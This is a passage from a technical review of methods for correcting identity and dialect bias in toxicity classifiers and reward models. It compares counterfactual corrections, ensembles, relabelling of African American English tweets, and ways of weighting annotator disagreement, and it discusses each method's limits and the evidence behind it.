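But the corrected classifier also missed more abuse. On tweets with neutral identity terms, a score that combines false positives and misses, where 100 is perfect, fell from 90.1 to 85.9 even though there were fewer false positives. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 293 harmless and 309 toxic tweets, which would mean the miss rate roughly doubled, from about 12% to 23%. This has little effect on overall accuracy because these tweets make up less than 5% of the test set.

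The result for terms listed as offensive, which include the form of the n-word ending in "-a", is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply only 14 harmless tweets, and the corrected classifier still flagged 10 of them. In the full dataset, annotators labelled 541 tweets containing that word as toxic and only 17 as harmless. If many of those 541 labels are wrong, the true false positive rate could be very different, and a method that learns from the same labels cannot detect the errors.

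Subtraction also can't remove a penalty that the other branches have learned. The whole-sentence branch still receives the word "gay" as input and is trained on the same labels, so it may pick up some of the same bias. Lu and colleagues did not study AAE as a dialect. They also warn that their word list may not match the words a classifier has learned to penalise.

### Correcting a closed classifier from outside

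Both of these methods require retraining the classifier, which a developer who rents one can't do. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) keep the original classifiers unchanged and train a small model on their scores. This model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It takes 34 scores from Detoxify and two internal Google classifiers and produces new scores for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence.

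The team measured bias in two ways. The average counterfactual variance uses sets of texts that differ only in the group they mention:

ACV = (1/N) × Σ variance of the scores in set i, over all N sets

One set asked for a funny meme celebrating a group's culture. An ensemble trained without any correction gave the request a hate score of 0.39 for Jewish culture and 0.02 for Catholic culture, a variance of about 0.034 for those two texts. After the correction, the scores were 0.01 and 0.00. ACV measures consistency, not accuracy, so the team added sliced averages:

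SA(group, label) = average score of the texts about that group with that label

A high sliced average among texts labelled safe corresponds to false positives, and a low one among texts labelled unsafe corresponds to false negatives. Neither measure requires a threshold, so both suit a classifier whose users choose their own thresholds.

To correct the ensemble, the team first added copies of each training text for the other groups. They then drew extra examples from the groups on which the uncorrected ensemble did worst:

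P(drawing from a group) ∝ exp(β × L)

For safe texts, L is the group's sliced average, and for unsafe texts it is 1 minus that average. When β is 10, a group whose safe texts average 0.3 supplies about 7.4 times as many extra examples as one whose safe texts average 0.1.

The corrected ensemble's ACV was 66% lower for hate and 62% lower for violence. Variance squares the differences, so the typical spread in scores fell by less, about 42% and 38%. Detection of hate became 1.8% worse on the original test set but about 14% better on a version with more groups. Some individual scores changed a lot, falling from 0.50 to 0.02 for a request for advice for someone coming out as gay and rising from 0.11 to 0.94 for a request for a letter threatening Latinos. The main comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the extra copies from that of the reweighting.

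The method also needs careful tuning. When Sturman and colleagues gave the extra safe examples very little weight, the ACV on safe texts increased about twentyfold. In another test, on unsafe texts about sexual orientation, raising β reduced the largest difference in average score between groups from 0.122 to 0.070.

For a developer who can't retrain a classifier, this is the most practical of these methods, but it can use only the information in the original scores. If a harmless AAE sentence and an abusive one receive the same 34 scores, the ensemble must rate them the same. The team acknowledges that performance may suffer badly if every useful score has similar biases. Adding a classifier that makes different errors could help more than further reweighting the existing scores. The developer may also have to retrain the ensemble when one of the original classifiers is updated, which would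 have been a recurring problem with Perspective.

The labels are another weak point. Google's language model PaLM wrote many of the texts and rewrote others for different groups. Each rewritten copy kept the original's label, though rewriting could change the meaning. The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro to look for copies where this had happened. In one, a request for an LGBTQ+ bar had become a request for a "cool straight bar", which could sound exclusionary. After a manual review, the team removed only 43 of about 16,000 texts. The groups covered race, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not dialect.

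### What "toxic" means inside CausalDetox

A developer with access to a language model's weights can make the correction without the classifier. CausalDetox, described in the previous section, uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences to set the direction in which it shifts a model's attention heads, so whoever writes the pairs defines toxicity.

For two of the three datasets, Wang and colleagues used the language model Vicuna-13B to write the pairs. They asked it for one toxic and one polite, non-toxic paraphrase of each sentence, without defining toxicity. In the third, ParaDetox, people had written the non-toxic versions. Detoxify then scored the model's output, so Jigsaw's labels also influenced the evaluation. The two people who rated a sample of the outputs had both co-written the paper.

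In a control experiment, matching toxic sentences with the wrong non-toxic versions gave an average toxicity score of 0.248, almost the same as with no intervention. The method therefore relies on whatever differs within each pair. Because Vicuna's instructions asked for politeness, the difference probably includes tone as well as harm. If Vicuna also turned informal or AAE wording into standard English, the intervention would steer the model away from that wording too.

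The study could have measured effects by group, since ToxiGen's sentences are about specific groups, but the only drawback it reports is lower accuracy on maths problems. With 36 heads altered, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 46.7%.

### Reward models that react to identity

Researchers have also applied causal corrections to the reward models that score a language model's replies during training. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained a reward model on 35,567 examples that mentioned demographic groups, which they sorted into 60 categories. They added a penalty for differences in reward distributions between the categories. The penalty can offset the bias of raters who mark down every reply about one group, which a method that trusts the labels can't do. But it assumes that replies about different groups are equally good on average. Equal distributions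 also don't guarantee equal treatment of individual texts, as Veitch and colleagues showed.

The team then trained language models with the new rewards and asked them to make decisions about people, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. The team measured bias as the estimated effect of a person's demographics on the decision, where zero means no effect. The version with the lowest average bias gave these results.

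| Attribute and how the prompt conveyed it | Ordinary reward model | Causal reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, implied | 0.181 | 0.070 |
| Race, implied | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Age, implied | 0.261 | 0.036 |
| Gender, stated | 0.032 | 0.009 |
| Race, stated | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Age, stated | 0.007 | 0.018 |

The penalty helped most with implied age and hardly at all with implied race, and it made the effect of stated age slightly worse. The tests involved decisions about people rather than judgements of toxicity, so the results don't show whether the reward model would treat harmless text about each group alike.

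*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that leaves the reward model unchanged, as Sturman and colleagues do with classifiers. Demir, Shen and colleagues found that Skywork, a widely available reward model, scored identical replies higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, or a man instead of a woman. They train with GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt. This cancels any bonus that all the replies share, but not a preference for different kinds of reply depending on whether the prompt mentions a woman or a man. Ordinary training with these rewards made the language model more helpful but also more biased.

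The correction penalises the model when its replies for one group would earn more than its replies for the other. Comparing rewards across the two prompts would be unreliable, because reward models learn only to rank replies to the same prompt. In their most effective version, the team therefore scores both sets of replies under one prompt:

gap = average reward for replies written to prompt A − average reward for replies written to prompt B, with the identity words swapped to fit A

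Demir and colleagues calculate the same gap under prompt B and train the model to shrink both gaps. They apply the penalty only to pairs in which identity should make no difference, according to rules they wrote with domain experts. This deals with asymmetric cases more directly than penalising every pair, but someone still has to decide which cases are asymmetric. They call such decisions contestable and do not plan to release the detailed criteria they used to judge replies.

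All four corrections slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. One made the model predict the same next words for both prompts. That model did well on multiple-choice tests but still inserted remarks about identity into longer answers. The experiments covered only race (Black and white people) and gender (women and men). Three other language models judged the longer answers.

### Whether any method reports zero disparity

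| Method | Access needed | Disparity left | Groups compared | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Retrain the classifier | Score gap of 0; miss rates differ by 0.114 on average | 35 identity terms | Raters of forum comments |
| Pairing penalty, λ = 5 | Retrain the classifier | Score gap of 0.002; miss rates differ by 0.112 on average | 35 identity terms | Raters of forum comments |
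| Subtracting the direct effect | Retrain the classifier | False positive rates from 2.9% to 71.4% | Types of word, not individual groups | Annotators of the 2018 tweets |
| Ensemble | Scores only | About a third of the variance | Race, religion, gender, sexual orientation | The researchers' policy, with labels copied to rewritten texts |
| CausalDetox | Language model's weights | Not measured | None | Vicuna, human rewriters and Detoxify |
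| Causal reward model | Retrain the reward model | Effects from 0.002 to 0.213 | Gender, race, age | None needed; the test compares decisions |
| Matched rewards | Reward scores and the language model's weights | More than in the starting model | Black and white, female and male | Expert rules and three language models |

Blindness is the only method with exactly zero disparity in scores, but false positive rates on the same 35 terms still differed by an average of 0.039, and miss rates differed more than they did before the correction.

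None of these studies compared error rates using judgements from members of the groups concerned, and none tested AAE. Their results are therefore strongest for identity terms in harmless sentences, where most people would agree on the right label. They provide little evidence of how the methods would handle label bias, as with "I saw his ass yesterday".

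## Correcting the labels, and whether a correction carries downstream

Most of the corrections in the previous section keep the existing labels, including any that are wrong. To correct the labels, a developer needs information from another source.

### Why labels don't reveal their own bias

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, define label bias using two error rates for each group g:

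π₀(g) = P(labelled toxic | harmless, group g)

π₁(g) = P(labelled harmless | toxic, group g)

The labels are biased if either rate differs between groups. If t is the share of a group's texts that are actually toxic, then

share labelled toxic = t × (1 − π₁) + (1 − t) × π₀

The dataset gives only the left side. Suppose annotators labelled 40% of AAE tweets toxic. Perhaps 40% are toxic and the annotators made no mistakes. Or perhaps 20% are toxic, and the annotators caught all of those but also labelled a quarter of the harmless ones toxic (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4). Both explanations fit the same tweets and labels, so nobody can tell which is right from this dataset alone.

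A researcher can assume, for example, that every group has the same true share of toxic texts. *How to be fair?* (2024) works out which unbiased worlds could have produced the biased data under that assumption. Some datasets are hard to reconcile with the assumption, and those that fit it are consistent with a range of unbiased worlds. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes a particular relationship between the true labels and the biased ones, and uses it to reweight the training data. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) warns that such assumptions may not hold for every group, and that the results of causal methods depend heavily on the structure of the causal model, which researchers usually can't verify.

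Hiring more annotators of the same kind helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each annotator wrongly marks 30% of harmless AAE sentences as toxic. If their errors are independent, a majority of ten annotators will mislabel only about 5% of the sentences. If they all misread the same 30% because none of them knows the dialect, the majority will mislabel 30%, however many annotators the developer hires. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that several labels per item can be enough to recover the true label, but its result requires the labels to be independent. For items with several kinds of label, *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that three noisy labels are not enough when they lack the necessary independence.

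A developer can get outside information by recruiting annotators who know the dialect, by telling existing annotators about it, as Sap and colleagues did, or by using a small sample whose labels the developer has good reason to trust. In the example above, AAE speakers could review 50 of the tweets labelled toxic. They would find about 25 harmless tweets if the second explanation were right and none if the first were.

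Li and colleagues try to find wrong labels with less information, using only the group that each text concerns. Their method trains a separate classifier for each group and deletes texts whose labels clearly conflict with its predictions. For example, if the texts labelled harmless in one group have an average score of 0.3, the method deletes any text in that group that is labelled toxic but scores below 0.3. They tested the method on posts about young adults and seniors, checking the results against a trusted but more expensive measure that rates each post on eight aspects of hate. The method found more of the wrong labels than a version that ignored groups, with about the same precision.

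However, this method can find only labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the group's. If annotators nearly always mark "his ass" as offensive, the classifier for AAE learns to do the same, and the wrong labels stay. Li and colleagues also needed the trusted judgements to check whether the method had worked.

### Debiasing compared with relabelling

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared methods that keep the labels with one that changes them. They used about 86,000 tweets from the 2018 dataset in which Sap and colleagues had found label bias, and fine-tuned every classifier from RoBERTa.

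One method trains two classifiers together. The first sees only suspect features, such as counts of swear words and identity terms or the estimated dialect. The second sees the whole tweet. Their combined prediction is

combined probability ∝ p(x) × b(x)^g(x)

Here p is the full classifier's probability, b is the limited classifier's, and g is a learned measure of how much to rely on the limited one. Because the limited classifier already accounts for the suspect features, the full one gains less from relying on them during training. After training, the developer discards the limited classifier.

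The other methods train on only a third of the tweets. AFLite removes tweets that simple classifiers predict correctly, on the theory that superficial patterns make these tweets easy. DataMaps sorts tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard by how a model's confidence in the given label changes during training.

The table shows the percentage of harmless tweets that each classifier flagged. F1 accounts for both false positives and misses, and a perfect score is 100. The last column is the flag rate for tweets by African American authors divided by the rate for white authors, in a separate collection whose authors had reported their race.

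| Training | F1 | Neutral identity terms | Swear words | AAE | Ratio by author's race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.3 | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% | 1.74 |
| Two classifiers, listed words | 86.9 | 11.2% | 44.6% | – | – |
| Two classifiers, dialect | 92.3 | – | – | 16.1% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 92.2 | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 11.3% | 68.0% | 16.8% | 1.59 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.5 | 7.4% | 64.4% | 16.0% | 1.80 |
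| Hard third | 92.6 | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% | 1.84 |
| Easy third | 91.9 | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% | 1.94 |
| Relabelled AAE | 91.6 | – | – | 12.7% | 1.53 |

The method that targets listed words greatly reduced false positives on swear words. But F1 on tweets with swear words also fell, from 97.3 to 90.4, so the classifier must have missed more abuse. False positives on neutral identity terms rose slightly. The uncorrected classifier flagged 85.7% of harmless tweets containing identity terms that can be offensive, including reclaimed slurs, and no method reduced this below 71.4%.

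Among the methods that kept the original labels, training on the hard tweets worked best, reducing false positives on identity terms and African American English (AAE) without lowering F1. But it reduced flags on white authors' tweets by a larger proportion than flags on African American authors' tweets, so African American authors were flagged more often relative to white authors than before. Training on the easy tweets gave the fewest false positives on neutral identity terms, even though those terms were more strongly linked to the toxic label in that third of the data than in the full dataset. Weakening a link in the training data therefore does not reliably predict how the classifier will behave.

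The test labels are also unreliable. One tweet labelled toxic reads "I wish I wasn't so annoying like I even piss myself off." The classifier trained on hard tweets classified it as harmless, which counted as an error.

Zhou and colleagues relabelled tweets on the assumption that a tweet deserves the same label in either dialect. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, four AAE sentences from a linguist's work, including "I saw his ass yesterday", with their translations into white-aligned English. GPT-3 then translated each AAE tweet in the training data. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or about 12%.

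The relabelled data gave the lowest false positive rate on AAE and the lowest ratio between the flagging rates for African American and white authors. The share of African American authors' tweets that the classifier flagged fell from 12.6% to 10.6%, and the share for white authors from 7.2% to 6.9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that debiasing is much less effective than relabelling. Their results better support the claim that it is less effective than the claim that it is much less effective, because the hard third came within about one percentage point of the relabelled data's false positive rate on AAE, and even a random third lowered the ratio to 1.60.

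The new labels are also synthetic, since a language model wrote the translations and a classifier trained on the original labels, or on the translated tweets, labeled them. If GPT-3 dropped an insult while translating, the procedure could relabel real abuse as harmless. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. If that rate holds for all 954 changes, about 150 were wrong. The procedure also corrects only toxic labels, so it can't find abuse that annotators missed.

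Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration and warn against using the procedure in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE. They recommend translations written by people and labels from AAE speakers or experts. Newer models might translate better, but a developer would still need AAE speakers to check the results.

### Which source of bias matters most

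*On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (Elsafoury and Katsigiannis, 2023) compared corrections for different sources of bias, using three language models and the Civil Comments dataset. Representation bias consists of stereotypes that a language model learned before it was trained to detect toxicity. Selection bias means that one group appears with the toxic label more often than another. Overamplification bias, as the paper uses the term, occurs when training exaggerates differences in how often and in what contexts groups appear.

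To remove stereotypes, they subtracted the directions in the model's internal representation that distinguish identity words. To correct selection bias, they added reworded toxic comments until each group had about as many toxic comments as harmless ones. For overamplification, they copied each comment with the identity swapped, so that every group appeared in the same contexts. The results below are for RoBERTa and show the gaps, in percentage points, between Christians and the average for Jews and Muslims, and between white people and the average for Black and Asian people.

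| Correction | AUC | Religion: false positive gap | Religion: miss gap | Race: false positive gap | Race: miss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 2.2 | 16.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Stereotypes removed before training | 0.843 (religion), 0.854 (race) | 2.1 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Extra toxic comments | 0.842 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Identity-swapped copies | 0.873 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
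| Stereotypes removed after training | 0.523 (religion), 0.561 (race) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The swapped copies helped most. In six of the nine combinations of three models and three attributes (gender, race and religion), they narrowed the gaps in false positives, misses and AUC all at once. Adding toxic comments did so in two combinations, and removing stereotypes before training did so in one. However, the table shows that the swapped copies widened RoBERTa's gaps for race.

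The zeros in the last row come from a classifier that no longer worked. Its AUC was near 0.5, so it separated toxic comments from non-toxic ones hardly better than chance. It treated groups equally because it flagged almost every comment or almost none.

The swapped copies succeeded partly because of how Elsafoury and Katsigiannis tested them. They balanced the test comments by swapping identities too, and each copy kept the original label. The copies also equalised each group's share of toxic comments, so the experiment doesn't separate overamplification from selection bias. Unlike Garg and colleagues, they also swapped identities in toxic comments, arguing that toxic and harmless comments about each group used similar common words. That similarity is weak evidence that a swap leaves a comment's meaning unchanged.

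The researchers did not study label bias because they had no information about the annotators. Swapping the identities mentioned in a text would not correct this bias, because each copy would keep the original label even if that label was wrong.

### Whether a repair survives the next stage

Removing stereotypes before training had little consistent effect in that study. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) had tested this more directly by changing the bias in RoBERTa before training it further on one of two tasks. The tasks were detecting toxicity in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used and guessing people's occupations from online biographies.

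Before this further training, they measured bias by having RoBERTa complete sentences about people from different groups, such as "gay people are", and scoring how negative the suggested words were. Afterwards, they measured how often the toxicity classifier wrongly flagged comments mentioning each group. They also tried adding random noise to RoBERTa's word representations, and starting from an untrained version of the model.

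These changes greatly altered the bias at the first stage but had much less effect on the finished classifiers. In the toxicity classifier, adding noise or skipping the earlier training slightly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink. In the occupation classifier, removing gender stereotypes from RoBERTa made almost no difference. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

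A statistical analysis suggested that the further training data mattered more than the negativity of RoBERTa's suggestions. A 10% increase in how often an identity term appeared in toxic comments was associated with a 6.3% increase in the term's false positive rate. A typical difference between terms in the negativity of RoBERTa's suggestions was associated with an increase of only 3.7%.

Repairing the later data was not enough either. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment mentioning an identity term, the classifier built on ordinary RoBERTa kept nearly the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). The pattern disappeared only when they also used a version of RoBERTa with no earlier training. Bias can therefore enter a classifier through either the model or the later dataset, even after a developer has removed it from the other.

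Steed and colleagues studied whether bias passes from a language model to a classifier. When a developer uses a classifier to filter training data or set rewards, bias would pass from the classifier to the language model instead, so their results don't establish whether correcting the classifier would make the language model less biased. Steed and colleagues also note that their results may not apply to bias against African American English.

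Part of a correction would probably be lost when the classifier supplies a reward. Suppose a harmless sentence containing "gay" scores 0.55 for toxicity and an equally likely alternative scores 0.05. A correction lowers the first score to 0.45, which removes the false positive at a threshold of 0.5. With β at 0.1, the formula for reinforcement learning given earlier predicts that the model will choose the sentence with "gay" 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% before the correction. The classifier would look fully corrected when judged by its error rate, but the language model would still almost never use the word.

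To test a corrected filter, researchers would train the same language model on data filtered with the original classifier, data filtered with the corrected one, and a random sample of the same size. Both filters should remove the same amount of text, or the corrected one might look better just because it removed less. To test a corrected reward, they would train one copy of a finished model with the original reward and another with the corrected one, adjusting the training so that both copies reduced real abuse equally. In both tests, members of the affected groups would have to judge the output, because grading it with the corrected classifier would be circular. The researchers would also need to count how often each model usefully discusses each group, test each model on AAE, and repeat the training to allow for chance.

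A further experiment could train four models, one for each combination of corrected or uncorrected filter and corrected or uncorrected reward. If the model with only the filter corrected was as biased as the model with neither corrected, the reward stage would have undone the filter's correction.

### When communities disagree

All of these tests need a reference judgement, and a critic may object that no neutral one exists. Communities disagree about what is toxic, so on this view, correcting one group's labels only replaces them with another group's opinion.

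Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked 828 Americans whether posts would be toxic to the group each post was about. Members of the group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, but for posts about Asian people they more often overlooked harm that members saw. Annotators for any one target group also agreed only moderately with each other, so there may be no single community view to adopt.

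But people can disagree because one of them has misunderstood the text. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, sorts its annotators' disagreements by cause. Some came from plain mistakes, some were between answers that could both be right, some followed from an earlier disagreement about the same comment, and the rest could not be reduced to any of these. An annotator who doesn't know that "his ass" can simply mean "him" has made a mistake about English, and correcting it doesn't require choosing between two communities' values.

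The usual practice for the disagreements that remain is to average the labels or take a majority vote. This favours whichever group supplies the most annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the annotators.

Suvarna and colleagues tested how much the choice of annotators matters by training the same language model on labels from members, from outsiders, or from a majority vote of both. Measured against members' judgements, the model was 75.2% accurate when trained on members' labels, 72.3% on outsiders' labels and 74.9% on the majority vote. Perspective scored 58.6% on the same test. Of the 669 test posts, the model trained on members' labels got about 19 more right than the one trained on outsiders' labels, but only about two more than the one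 trained on the majority vote. That two-post difference doesn't show that ordinary averaging is harmless, because half of the annotators for each post were members, which is far from typical.

Instead of averaging, a classifier can learn each group's judgement separately. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, describe a shift in research towards such methods. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, predict how annotators from group a would judge a text x about group t, then combine the predictions:

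score(x, t) = Σ π(a, t) × P(toxic | x, a, t), over all annotator groups a

The weights π add up to 1, and whoever deploys the classifier can choose them without retraining it. The example below uses invented predictions for an insulting greeting with a reclaimed slur. The predicted chance that an annotator calls the greeting toxic is 0.2 for Black annotators, 0.4 for Latino annotators, 0.5 for Asian annotators and 0.7 for white annotators.

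| Weights | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| By share of annotators: 70% white, 10% each for the others | 0.60 | Flagged |
| Equal for all four groups | 0.45 | Passed |
| Black annotators only | 0.20 | Passed |

In their tests, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to annotators from the targeted group. On a collection of social media posts, their classifier's F1 averaged 0.65 across groups, where 1 is perfect. A classifier given the annotator's group as extra words in the text scored 0.55, and one that considered only the target scored 0.49. The gap between groups in the share of toxic posts caught was 17 percentage points, compared with 23 and 29 for the other two. Their classifier still missed 47% of the toxic posts about Asian people and 30% of those about Black people. The gap also doesn't account for harmless posts wrongly flagged as toxic.

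When software had to identify the group a post was about, as it would in practice, F1 fell to 0.59. The team left out three of the seven racial groups in the collection because too few annotators had judged posts about them. The classifier therefore never learned those groups' judgements, and a deployer can't give them weight.

Letting the deployer choose the weights makes the decision visible, as a written policy does for guard models, but doesn't justify it. A company could pick the weights that produce the fewest complaints. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness evaluations in this field describe how treatment differs without setting a standard for how it should differ. A developer using a third-party classifier that returns a single score can't choose the weights, because someone else has already combined the judgements.

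In the earlier equation f = r + e, each set of weights gives a different reference r and so a different error e. If a classifier scores the greeting at 0.45, the score is 0.25 above Black annotators' reference and 0.25 below white annotators', so no correction can bring both errors to zero. But few annotators in any of these groups would call "I am a gay man" toxic, so a score of 0.60 for that sentence is too high whichever weights the deployer chooses.
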